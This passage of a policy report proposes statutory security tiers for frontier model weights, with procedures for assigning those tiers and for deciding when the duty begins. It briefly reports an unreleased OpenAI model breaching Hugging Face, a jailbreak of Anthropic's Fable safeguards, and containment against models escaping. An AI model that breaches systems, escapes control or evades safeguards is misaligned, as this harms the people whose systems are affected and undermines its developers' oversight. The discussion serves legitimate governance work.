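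The two companies agree on SL4 for a model that can fully automate research, but they differ over a model that only speeds it up. Google DeepMind recommends SL3 for the latter because it expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so a thief who took only the weights would get less. Anthropic asks for roughly SL4 in both cases, partly because its threshold for acceleration, a doubling in the pace of progress, is more demanding than Google DeepMind's "substantially accelerating".

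### Levels that depend on what others do

Both companies make their highest security level depend on what other developers do. Google DeepMind thinks the whole field must adopt SL4 together. According to GovAI, Anthropic worries that a company meeting such requirements alone might fall behind less careful competitors, which Anthropic thinks would be bad for safety. A statute largely removes this problem among the developers it covers, since they would all have to meet the same requirements, but it does nothing about developers abroad.

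Anthropic also adjusts the level to the strongest plausible attackers who have not joined a credible safety regime. For example, if the United States and China agreed on security rules and could verify them, neither would need to treat the other as a threat to its weights, and SL4 might be more than either needed. This adjustment is sensible policy but would be risky in a statute, because a developer could argue that a rival government was already "credibly" bound. The legislature can lower the level if such an agreement is reached.

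Google DeepMind's version would be worse to copy into law, because it lets the company treat its security as adequate if it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. Suppose three developers each have a model that automates AI research, and all three protect it at SL2. Each could cite the other two as a reason not to improve its security. As with the exemption in the EU's Code, that argument is valid when anyone can download an equally capable model, but it shouldn't apply when the other model is just poorly protected, since the law can require better protection for both.

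### How well the frameworks pair risks with safeguards

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gave supporting quotes and reasons for every score. One of their tests, close to the subject of Schedule B, is whether a framework pairs each measurable sign of risk with a measurable standard that the company's safeguards must meet if a model shows that sign. The safeguards include what the researchers call containment, meaning security against the model being stolen or escaping.

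| Area | Median company | Best score on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Pairing risks with safeguards falls under analysis and evaluation, one of the four areas scored. A company that copied the best answer from any competitor on every criterion would still score only 39% in that area, the lowest achievable maximum of the four. A legislature could therefore improve on any single framework by combining the best parts of them all, but it would find less to copy for the pairing than for governance. Companies' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

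The grades measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do, and the graders had to use judgment. The grades also predate the 2026 versions of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks. The most useful finding for Schedule B is probably that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without that definition, a company can't show why a capability needs SL3 rather than SL2 or SL4, and an outsider can't show that the company chose wrongly.

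### What each higher level costs

Google DeepMind (2025) says it matches levels to capabilities partly to balance safety against "access and innovation". None of the three companies gives a price for any level in its framework, so the table describes the likely types of cost without estimating amounts.

| Level | Money | Research speed | Staff access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Mostly the normal security budget of a large technology company | Little effect | Staff can't keep weights on their own devices |
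| SL3 | Insider risk staff, vetting, constant monitoring and new internal tools | Delays for approvals | Most researchers use the model without touching the weights |
| SL4 | Special hardware and better-protected data centers | Slow transfers of weights and fewer outside tools | Only a small group gets near the weights |
| SL5 | Isolated facilities, probably with government help | Research on a network cut off from the outside | Possibly vetting to government standards |

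Keeping one security post staffed day and night takes about five employees, allowing for leave. At $300,000 a year per employee, including overheads, one post would cost $1.5 million a year and ten would cost $15 million. A leading developer can easily afford this, but a start-up might not be able to.

Safeguards that use computing power can cost far more. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. That monitoring is meant to detect dangerous model behavior, not to secure weights, but a security measure with similar overhead would add $200 million a year to a $1 billion annual computing bill.

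At SL3, the main burden is the time researchers lose. In 2024 Anthropic planned to end permanent high-level access to weights. An employee would have to give a reason, confirm it with a hardware device, and get a colleague's approval, and the access would end afterwards. If 50 researchers each waited 15 minutes for approval twice a day, the company would lose 25 hours of work daily, about as much as three full-time researchers work in a day. Better tools can reduce this loss by letting people run experiments without access to the weights.

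SL4 can interfere with a developer's work. Under a limit of one megabyte per second, moving a two-terabyte checkpoint to another data center would take 23 days. The developer would instead have to carry the weights on physical media, build a separate secure connection or stop moving them. Commercial customers also expect the model to be online at all times, and RAND notes that this restricts how far a developer can isolate it.

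Adding protection in the middle of a project can delay training. After the Hugging Face incident in 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its infrastructure. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted a major one on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. These measures were mainly meant to contain the models, so the delay is only a rough guide to how much adding weight security would slow a project.

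The highest levels would also change who can work at an AI company. ISL1 and ISL2 add little burden, but to protect research methods at ISL4 or ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect measures such as shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They think weights are easier to protect without disrupting everyone, because a company can keep them in a few places. A rule that protected both weights and methods at level 4 would be much more burdensome than one that covered weights alone.

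A legislature can compare the cost of a higher level with the loss it prevents. If C is the extra yearly cost, and the higher level cuts the yearly chance of theft from p₁ to p₂, the level is worth having when the expected harm from one theft, H, meets this condition:

H > C / (p₁ − p₂)

Suppose moving from SL3 to SL4 costs $500 million a year and cuts the chance of theft by a state from 20% to 5%. The move is worthwhile if the expected harm from such a theft exceeds about $3.3 billion. If one in a hundred state thefts of the pathogen model eventually led to a $100 billion attack, the expected harm would be $1 billion, too little to justify SL4. Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from the theft of a model that automates AI research, but the legislature only has to decide whether it is likely to exceed $3.3 billion. Under this test, unlike the one in the FRONTIER Act, a developer could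 not skip a worthwhile precaution because its model has large benefits.

### One ladder or several

Schedule B could use one scale for every hazard, as the November proposal for government hazard levels would. A model at hazard level 3 would need the same protection whether its danger lay in biology, cyberattack or research. The public could easily understand this system, and each model would have a single hazard level.

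The agency would then have to decide which ability in biology is equivalent to which ability in AI research. That would be awkward. Google DeepMind, for example, calls both its biological threshold and its threshold for full research automation "level 1", but recommends SL2+ for the first and SL4 for the second. Anthropic similarly concluded in March 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

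If each hazard has its own ladder, the agency can justify each security level separately and change one without reopening the others. The developer must still protect the whole model at the highest level any hazard requires, because all of the model's abilities are stored in the same weights. A model that needs SL3 for biology, SL4 for cyberattack and SL2 for research would need SL4 overall.

Separate ladders also give developers a reason to remove dangerous abilities. A version of the model trained without the relevant biology could have a lower security level if testers could not restore the ability with further training. However, separate ladders can miss combinations, such as a model that falls just short of two thresholds but could help one attacker with both kinds of work. The agency would need the power to assign such a model a higher level.

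### A draft of Schedule B

Separate ladders are the better choice for a statute, and a short version could read:

> The developer shall protect a model's weights against theft by:
>
> (a) attackers up to class OC3, including its own employees, if the model can help novices make a known biological weapon;
>
> (b) attackers up to class OC4, if the model can replace the specialists needed to develop a novel biological weapon;
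>
> (c) attackers up to class OC4, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, and up to class OC3 once the agency finds that defenders have had time to adapt;
>
> (d) attackers up to class OC4, if the model can automate AI research.
>
> If a model has more than one of these capabilities, the strictest requirement applies. The agency shall define the attacker classes and review the definitions every year.

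Paragraph (c) is the least certain because it requires the agency to make and defend a finding based on Google DeepMind's argument about adaptation. Adopting paragraph (d) means accepting the risk of an OC5 operation.

The draft names attackers instead of RAND's lists of controls because attackers' tools improve. With a model like Astra, an OC3 group could probably find flaws it would have missed in 2024, so the controls RAND listed for SL3 may no longer stop it. Google DeepMind similarly tied its levels to RAND's goals rather than to the specific measures.

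Developers would lose some certainty, because checking a list of controls is easier than proving that a criminal group would fail. The agency could restore much of that certainty by publishing controls it presumes sufficient for each class and updating them as attacks change. A developer that used those controls would meet the requirement unless the agency had evidence that they no longer worked.

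## Deciding who assigns the tier

Schedules A and B have no effect until someone finds that a particular model has a listed capability. That finding determines the model's tier and the security its developer must pay for. The evidence will often be unclear, as it was when METR and Anthropic assessed Anthropic's models against the company's threshold for automated research. A statute has to specify who decides in such cases.

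The realistic candidates are the developer, a government-licensed private verifier, a civilian agency, and a national security body such as the National Security Agency (NSA). The ratings below are rough and assume that the law compels the developer to cooperate.

| | Developer | Licensed verifier | Civilian agency | National security body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Complete, from the first checkpoint | Whatever the law compels | Whatever the law compels | The same, plus intelligence about attackers |
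| Expertise | Best on its own model | Good, if it can hire experienced testers | Good on standards, often short of testers | Strong on cyberattack, weaker on biology |
| Speed | Days | Weeks | Weeks or months | Hours, if it skips procedure |
| Independence from the developer | None | Doubtful if the developer hires it | High | High |
| Secrecy | Can withhold results as trade secrets | Can publish with redactions | Normally gives public reasons | Can classify both the test and the result |
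| Exposure to politics | Low | Low, except through its license | High if a political appointee decides | High, and hard for outsiders to detect |

### The developer knows the most and pays the bill

A developer can test a checkpoint the day it saves it, and it knows which prompts and tools bring out the model's abilities. But a developer that assigns its own tier has a conflict of interest, because the tier determines how much it must spend on security. California's SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice and the July text of the FRONTIER Act all allow this conflict, since they let developers define their own thresholds and apply them.

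In September 2026, 20 organizations asked Senate leaders to reject that approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) signed the letter along with groups as different as Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories want Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards, and they want mandatory, independent audits. The letter does not specify who should apply the standards to a particular model. Even with a well-written Schedule A, a government could still let each developer decide whether its own model fits the description.

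### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would give part of this job to independent verification organizations (IVOs), licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Only very large frontier developers would need an IVO. Each applicant for a license would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe fixes, and its staff's qualifications. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the bill's acceptable level of risk mitigation.

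Regulations would require verifiers to report their funding and revenue and to audit their own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest. But the developer would still choose and hire its verifier. A strict verifier could lose clients to a more lenient one, as rating agencies could before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose which agency rated the mortgage bonds they sold. The bill bans payments that depend on the audit's result for auditors who check whether a developer follows its framework, but a regulation would have to extend that ban to verifiers.

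The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license on any of these grounds:

- The verifier's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The verifier departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the industry.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It fails to meet its other duties under the bill.
- Models it verified do not reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

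If a verified model fell short, the verifier could keep its license if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to report doubtful cases, which partly offsets the pressure to please clients. The threat of lawsuits would add little to this incentive, because the bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophic harm unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

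A discussion draft from June 2026 would have licensed verifiers through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, according to Roll Call (2026). The July text gives that power to an Under Secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. It provides for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licenses, but they would have no vote.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry objected to the June draft because its audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets. For weight security, the more serious concern is that an attacker could reach the weights through a verifier's employee. The law can reduce that danger by having verifiers run their tests on the developer's servers, so they never hold a copy of the weights. The July text would let developers impose reasonable, narrow security rules on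 verifiers.

### Verifiers could recommend a higher tier but not impose one

Suppose a developer finds that its model falls just short of helping novices make a pathogen and keeps the weights at SL2. Its verifier disagrees and recommends SL3. Under the July text, the verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough.

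The bill would punish a developer for failing to reply, but it does not clearly punish one that replies and stays at SL2. The developer would still set the thresholds in its own framework, and no provision lets the verifier's finding replace the developer's. The Under Secretary could perhaps fix this, because the bill calls for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action". That phrase might apply to developers, but it appears in a list of rules about verifiers, so a developer would have a good argument that it does not. Publication would also put some pressure on the developer, although it could redact details of its security.

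The verifier's strongest option would be a referral to the Commerce Secretary, which it would have to make within 72 hours of concluding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order restricting the model's development, deployment or internal use, and could make the restrictions depend on whether "specified safeguards or security measures" are in place. The Secretary could therefore forbid a developer to run a model until its weights had SL3 protection, which is close to assigning a tier.

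Two details limit this route. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". On a literal reading, any serious risk that exists today would qualify, but a developer would argue that "imminent" must mean more. The emergency power also does not cover storage, although the bill's definition of catastrophic risk does. A developer could stop using a dangerous model but leave its weights on a poorly protected server, where a thief could still steal them. Drafters should add "storage" to the activities that an order can restrict.

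### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico obtained in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Registration would screen evaluators less strictly than the FRONTIER Act's licensing, which depends on findings about their independence and methods. A developer could pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not affect their independence.

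An evaluator that found a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, would report it to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block the model, Commerce would have to present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington. Only the judge could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

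A court protects developers well against favoritism, because a judge hears both sides and gives reasons, but it is less suited to assigning tiers. Judges can decide whether an official followed the rules, but they have no special ability to judge whether a trial with 153 novices proves that a model is safe. The draft also lets the judge only block or allow a model, while most capability findings call for something in between, such as better protection for the weights. Combining the draft with a tier rule would require an exception to its ban on other suspensions. Otherwise, a developer could argue that an order to stop using a model until its weights were protected at SL4 was a suspension that only a judge could impose.

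Anthropic's public proposals in June were broader. According to Quartz (2026), they covered protection of model weights and training infrastructure, and included penalties that would be tied to global revenue and would rise for repeat violations.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed giving the government a more direct role. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters account of the talks. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, the government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The government would therefore act before a judge did, the reverse of Anthropic's sequence. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, though Klobuchar wanted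 developers to work with government experts on testing.

Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that the senators might introduce the bill the following week, but by October a deal looked far off. The reported terms concern releases, but a weight security rule also has to cover models that a developer never releases.

### Objections to a government decider

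Londono (2026) discusses Senator Cantwell's principles in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Londono accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but wants one statute that overrides state law because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. For weight security, the patchwork would cost less than it does in most fields. If California assigned a model to SL3 and a federal agency assigned it to SL4, the developer would satisfy both by protecting the weights at SL4. The waste would come from defending the same test results in two proceedings. A state could avoid that by accepting the federal finding unless it had new evidence.

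The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a more basic objection. If the White House vets models before release, it can hold up a company's revenue and demand concessions unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes a similar argument from the left. It describes a hypothetical president who holds back one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

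Tiers could serve the same purpose. SL5 may still be out of reach, so an official who required it for a disfavored company's model would in effect be banning that model. That is a good reason to fix the security level for each capability in advance, as Schedule B does, so that whoever assigns the tier decides only what the model can do. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to attach conditions, including disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

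### The NSA's classified test

The US executive branch made such determinations several times in 2026 without a statute designed for the purpose. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

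The order does not attach a weight security level to the "covered frontier model" label. It tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but Breaking Defense (2026) reports that a developer cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objects in the same article that receiving the label "isn't voluntary at all".

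A developer has few ways to respond to the label. The agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", and the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order itself does not define the label, and warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers. Whoever assigns tiers therefore needs security that matches the sensitivity of the information they hold.

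Unlike the other candidates, the NSA knows what the strongest attackers can do. Secrecy is also useful in testing, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them. But the questions can stay secret while the threshold is public, and a developer needs to know the threshold to plan for the right level of security before it starts training.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

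On June 12, ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power, export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the controls would apply to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. The letter barred access by all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

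Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), but it may have had an informal warning. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays an account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, that the administration first asked the company to fix a flaw in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Sacks described a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, while Anthropic described a narrow one that exposed a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Testers could have settled much of this dispute by measuring both companies' models against a published threshold.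 Without one, the government also had no clear answer to the complaint that it had singled out a company it was already fighting in court.

Anthropic had no obvious place to appeal. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a single company immediately and without public comment. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the usual federal rules on judicial review, so a challenger would mainly have had to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic negotiated instead, but one of its customers, Legion, a legal technology company with Canadian staff, sued.

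On June 26 Commerce let a limited group of vetted users return to Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). Another developer could not tell from that explanation whether its own model would pass.

The episode also shows why export controls are a poor tool for assigning security tiers. Rozenshtein considers weights a better fit for export law than remote use of a model, which may not legally be an export. A control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, but it would have kept Anthropic's foreign staff without permanent residence, perhaps including researchers who could fix the flaw, away from the models. Export law sorts people by nationality and does not specify how well a developer must protect the weights from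 everyone, which a security tier has to do.

Giving the decision to a civilian agency, such as the Commerce Department, does not guarantee notice, reasons or an appeal unless the statute requires them.

### A framework that few developers have read

Other developers soon faced similar decisions. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to partners the government had vetted on June 26, but said it did not want this process to become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad release in July. That month, the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) described officials choosing which companies could use new models early. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

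The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic facts that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Large companies had an advantage because they had read the framework in a preview that largely left out open-source developers, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

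The table compares what a developer got, or would get, under each arrangement.

| Decision | Who decides | Notice | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label under Executive Order 14409 | NSA director | None required | Shared "as appropriate" | The order creates no enforceable rights |
| June 2026 letter | Commerce Department | 90 minutes to comply | No details in the letter, some verbal evidence | No clear route, so Anthropic negotiated |
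| FRONTIER Act emergency order (July text) | Commerce Secretary | Yes, unless the risk is too urgent | Written, with access to the information relied on | Hearing at Commerce, then federal court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge | Through the court case | Evidence presented to the judge | The judge rules before any block |
| Senate talks | The government, with the tester undecided | Not settled | Not settled | Federal court |

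The FRONTIER Act's procedure is the most detailed of these. A developer would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and would bear the burden of proving that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. Except on constitutional grounds, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a developer might wait more than six weeks for judicial review.

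The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the executive branch to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have stopped the June letter, because an official could cite foreign access or national security instead and argue that the limit did not apply.

### Nuclear facilities: the operator classifies and the department approves

The US Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. The contractor that runs a facility classifies it using the department's rules and tables. Under the department's 1992 standard, for example, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 were enough to put a facility in category 3, and 900 grams put it in category 2. The contractor then prepares a safety analysis, which the department must approve. At defense nuclear sites, an independent federal board can also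 publicly recommend changes, but the Energy Secretary may reject them. The board's position resembles that of the FRONTIER Act's verifiers.

AI regulators could copy this sequence. The operator makes the first classification because it knows the facility, but it applies the government's table and needs the government's approval. Approval would be harder for AI, because an official who doubts a capability score has to repeat the test. Officials therefore need access to the model as well as the developer's report.

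### Laboratories: the scientist assesses and a committee reviews

Biosafety levels leave more to judgment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish guidance on four levels, but each laboratory has to assess the risk of the work it plans. The same virus can call for different levels. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the CDC advised level 2 for routine tests on patient samples and level 3 for growing the virus.

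For research with recombinant DNA, NIH's guidelines have long required institutions that receive its funding to have a biosafety committee. The lead scientist proposes a biosafety level and the committee reviews it. The committee must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution.

A similar committee inside an AI company could challenge a low tier within days, before the company had spent months defending it. But the institution appoints its own committee and benefits from the research, so the committee should not make the final decision. The idea that the level depends on the activity also applies poorly to model weights. A laboratory can take fewer precautions when it stops growing a virus, but an archived copy of the weights is as useful to a thief as one in daily use.

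### Select agents: the government keeps the list

The government classifies select agents such as anthrax. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture list them by regulation and must review the lists at least every two years. A laboratory must register to work with one, and its staff need federal clearance. It cannot avoid these requirements by arguing that its own skill makes the agent less dangerous.

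However, a laboratory can ask the government to exclude a weakened strain by submitting scientific evidence, and it gets a written decision. If anyone later restores the strain's virulence, the exclusion ends. The same process would suit a model whose developer has removed a dangerous ability. The developer could apply for a lower tier with evidence that further training does not bring the ability back, and the model would return to the higher tier if someone found a way to restore it.

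A list works well for pathogens because anthrax stays the same from year to year, whereas developers release new models every few months. If the government listed dangerous models by name, the list would always be out of date. The government can instead list dangerous capabilities, which change more slowly, and let someone else do the first check on each model.

### A workable division of labor

These systems suggest splitting the decision. A civilian agency would write the thresholds and make the final finding, the developer would run the first tests and propose a tier, a licensed verifier would check the proposal, and national security agencies would contribute evidence. A statute could put it this way:

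> (a) The agency shall set the capability thresholds by regulation after public comment and publish them. (b) The developer shall test each covered model and propose a tier, with its evidence and reasons. (c) The agency shall appoint and pay a licensed verifier, which shall test the model and send its own recommendation to the agency and the developer at the same time. (d) The agency shall assign the tier within 30 days of receiving the recommendation and give its reasons in writing. Until then, the higher of the two proposed tiers applies. (e) National security agencies may submit evidence about a model or its likely attackers. The agency shall give the developer an unclassified summary and let the developer's cleared representatives see the rest.

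Under (c), a strict verifier would not lose clients, because developers could not choose a lenient one. The agency could recover the cost through fees, which the July text of the FRONTIER Act already imposes for its registration system. Paragraph (d) gives the verifier more power than that bill does, because the verifier's recommendation takes effect if it is higher than the developer's. A verifier could abuse this by always recommending the top tier, but its recommendation would stand only until the agency ruled, and the agency could revoke its license for bad work.

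Paragraph (e) keeps the NSA's knowledge in the process without having the NSA assign the tier. That knowledge matters most for Schedule B, because the agency has to define what each class of attacker can do. The November proposal for federal hazard levels would also draw on it.

The weak point is a possible shortage of verifiers and agency staff. The FRONTIER Act seems designed for a shortage of verifiers, because it would give very large developers a year to hire one after the first licensed verifier with room for clients appears. It would also have the Government Accountability Office report on the market every year. If no verifier is free, the agency should test the model itself. If it can't, the developer's proposal should stand temporarily, since the only alternative would be to punish a company for the government's lack of staff. The agency should still check the developer's evidence,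 starting with the most dangerous capabilities.

### The appeal route

A developer should be able to appeal a tier, but the deadlines for meeting its security requirements should keep running during the appeal. The developer could have 14 days to appeal to a panel of technical experts who played no part in the decision, and the panel could have 30 days to rule. The panel should see all the evidence, including the classified part, and be able to order a repeat of a disputed test. The agency should have to show why the evidence supports the tier it assigned, subject to the rule in Schedule A that unclear evidence counts against the developer.

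The assigned tier should stay in force during those 44 days. The earlier cost example assumed that SL4 costs $500 million a year more than SL3, which comes to about $60 million over 44 days. That money would be wasted if the developer turned out to be right, but the government can refund a fee or even compensate a company for an unjustified tier. Suspending the tier would be worse if the developer turned out to be wrong. In the same example, SL4 cut the yearly chance of theft by 15 percentage points, or about 1.8 points over 44 days, and the agency could not recover stolen weights by winning the appeal.

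After the panel rules, the developer could go to federal court. The judge would ask whether the agency stayed within the statute, followed its published threshold, considered the evidence and treated similar models alike. To allow that last comparison, the agency should publish a summary of every decision that gives the tier, the capability and the main reasons but omits details that would help a thief. A company that suspected favoritism could then point to a competitor's model with the same test results and a lower tier.

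## Setting when the duty begins

In the draft procedure above, the agency has 30 days to assign a tier after it receives a verifier's recommendation. By then the weights may have existed for months, and a thief who has copied the first dangerous checkpoint has the capability whatever the agency decides. A statute therefore needs a date by which the protection must be in place, separate from the date someone confirms that the model needs it.

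### Why release is too late

Developers often time their safety work around a model's release. Google DeepMind carries out its full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new model's first external deployment. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must complete a full risk assessment at least before they put a model on the market, and they can generally wait until then to send the AI Office their report on its risks and security. That timing makes sense for misuse by customers, who can't misuse a model before they have access to it, but a thief could steal the weights before release.

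Companies also use strong models internally before releasing them. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face in 2026 was unreleased, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Internal use tends to create more copies of the weights and connect more systems to them, which gives a thief more places to attack.

Companies may never release some of their models. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect that once a company is close to automating its own research, its best models will be worth more for internal work than for serving customers. A duty that began at release would never apply to a model kept for internal use, even though such a model is among those that most need protection from states.

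When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind's framework requires filters and monitoring only for external deployment, but it requires adequate weight security for further development as well. A statute can make the same distinction, because the two safeguards address dangers that begin at different times.

### Capability can rise after pretraining

A test at the end of pretraining would miss much of what a model eventually learns to do. Each round of reinforcement learning changes the weights, and the new weights may cross a threshold that the pretrained weights did not.

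Better tools or more inference compute can make a model more capable without changing its weights. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while it works, for example to reason for longer or make more attempts. The European Commission's Code lists "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" as possible reasons to update a risk assessment.

Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts to break into a server, and it can tell when it has succeeded. If it makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is:

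1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

Testers who allowed one attempt would find a fairly harmless model. A thief who could pay for 50 would have a dangerous one.

Testers should therefore measure what a capable thief could get the model to do. Google DeepMind tries to test models with the extra software and inference compute that people are likely to use with them. A checkpoint from the middle of training may score badly only because it has not yet learned to follow instructions. A thief could fix that with a short round of the usual post-training, so the developer should do the same before the test.

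### An invented timeline

Suppose a developer starts training on day 0 and the model crosses a capability threshold on day 61. The developer tests the model every 30 days and gets each result 10 days later. Moving to the required security level takes 180 days, and the developer starts that work when a test result shows that the model has crossed the threshold.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 60 | The developer tests the model, which is still just below the threshold |
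| 61 | The model crosses the threshold |
| 90 | The developer runs the next test |
| 100 | The result arrives and the security upgrade begins |
| 280 | The developer finishes the upgrade |

The dangerous weights are exposed for 280 − 61 = 219 days: 29 before the next test, 10 more before its result, and 180 during the upgrade. The earlier cost example assumed that moving from SL3 to SL4 cuts the yearly chance of theft by 15 percentage points. At that rate, 219 days without the upgrade add about 9 points to the chance of theft.

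More frequent testing would help only a little. If the developer tested every week and had results the next day, it would learn of the problem on day 64 and finish the upgrade on day 244. The weights would still be exposed for 183 days.

To be ready on day 61, the developer had to start the 180-day upgrade 119 days before training began. There was no checkpoint to test then, so the developer would have needed a forecast to know when to start.

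### What a pause on day 100 fixes

The developer could stop training as soon as it gets the result. The model would then get no more dangerous, and it would not cross a second threshold while the developer was still dealing with the first.

A pause alone does not protect the checkpoints saved between day 61 and day 100. They stay on the same servers with the same security until day 280, so the exposure is still 219 days. A thief may also have copied one before the developer knew it was dangerous.

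The pause is more useful if the developer also takes the weights offline. A model that nobody is using needs no network connection, so the developer could encrypt its checkpoints, move them to disconnected storage and divide the key among several people. If this took five days, the exposure would end on day 105, after 44 days instead of 219. The developer could not use or train the model until the upgrade was finished, but it could use its chips for less dangerous models.

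Deleting the later checkpoints and keeping the one from day 60 would still leave a risk, because a thief could bring that checkpoint to the threshold with one more day of training. Using the earlier invented figures of 100,000 chips at $3 an hour each, that day would cost $7.2 million. An OC3 group with $1 million could not afford it, but an OC4 operation with $10 million could, if it also had the chips, data and training code.

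A pause works better before the risky stage of training than in the middle of it, because a run that has not started has produced no checkpoints to steal. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the training OpenAI held back in August 2026 included its largest planned reinforcement learning run. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic similarly promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI notes. It no longer promises to pause if its competitors do not.

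### Four starting points compared

The same timeline gives very different results depending on when the legal duty begins. The table assumes that a formal determination comes 51 days after the developer's own result, with 21 days for a verifier and 30 for the agency. It also assumes that the developer releases the model on day 300 and must finish the upgrade by then.

| When the duty begins | Protection in place | Days exposed | Main weakness |
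|---|---|---|---|
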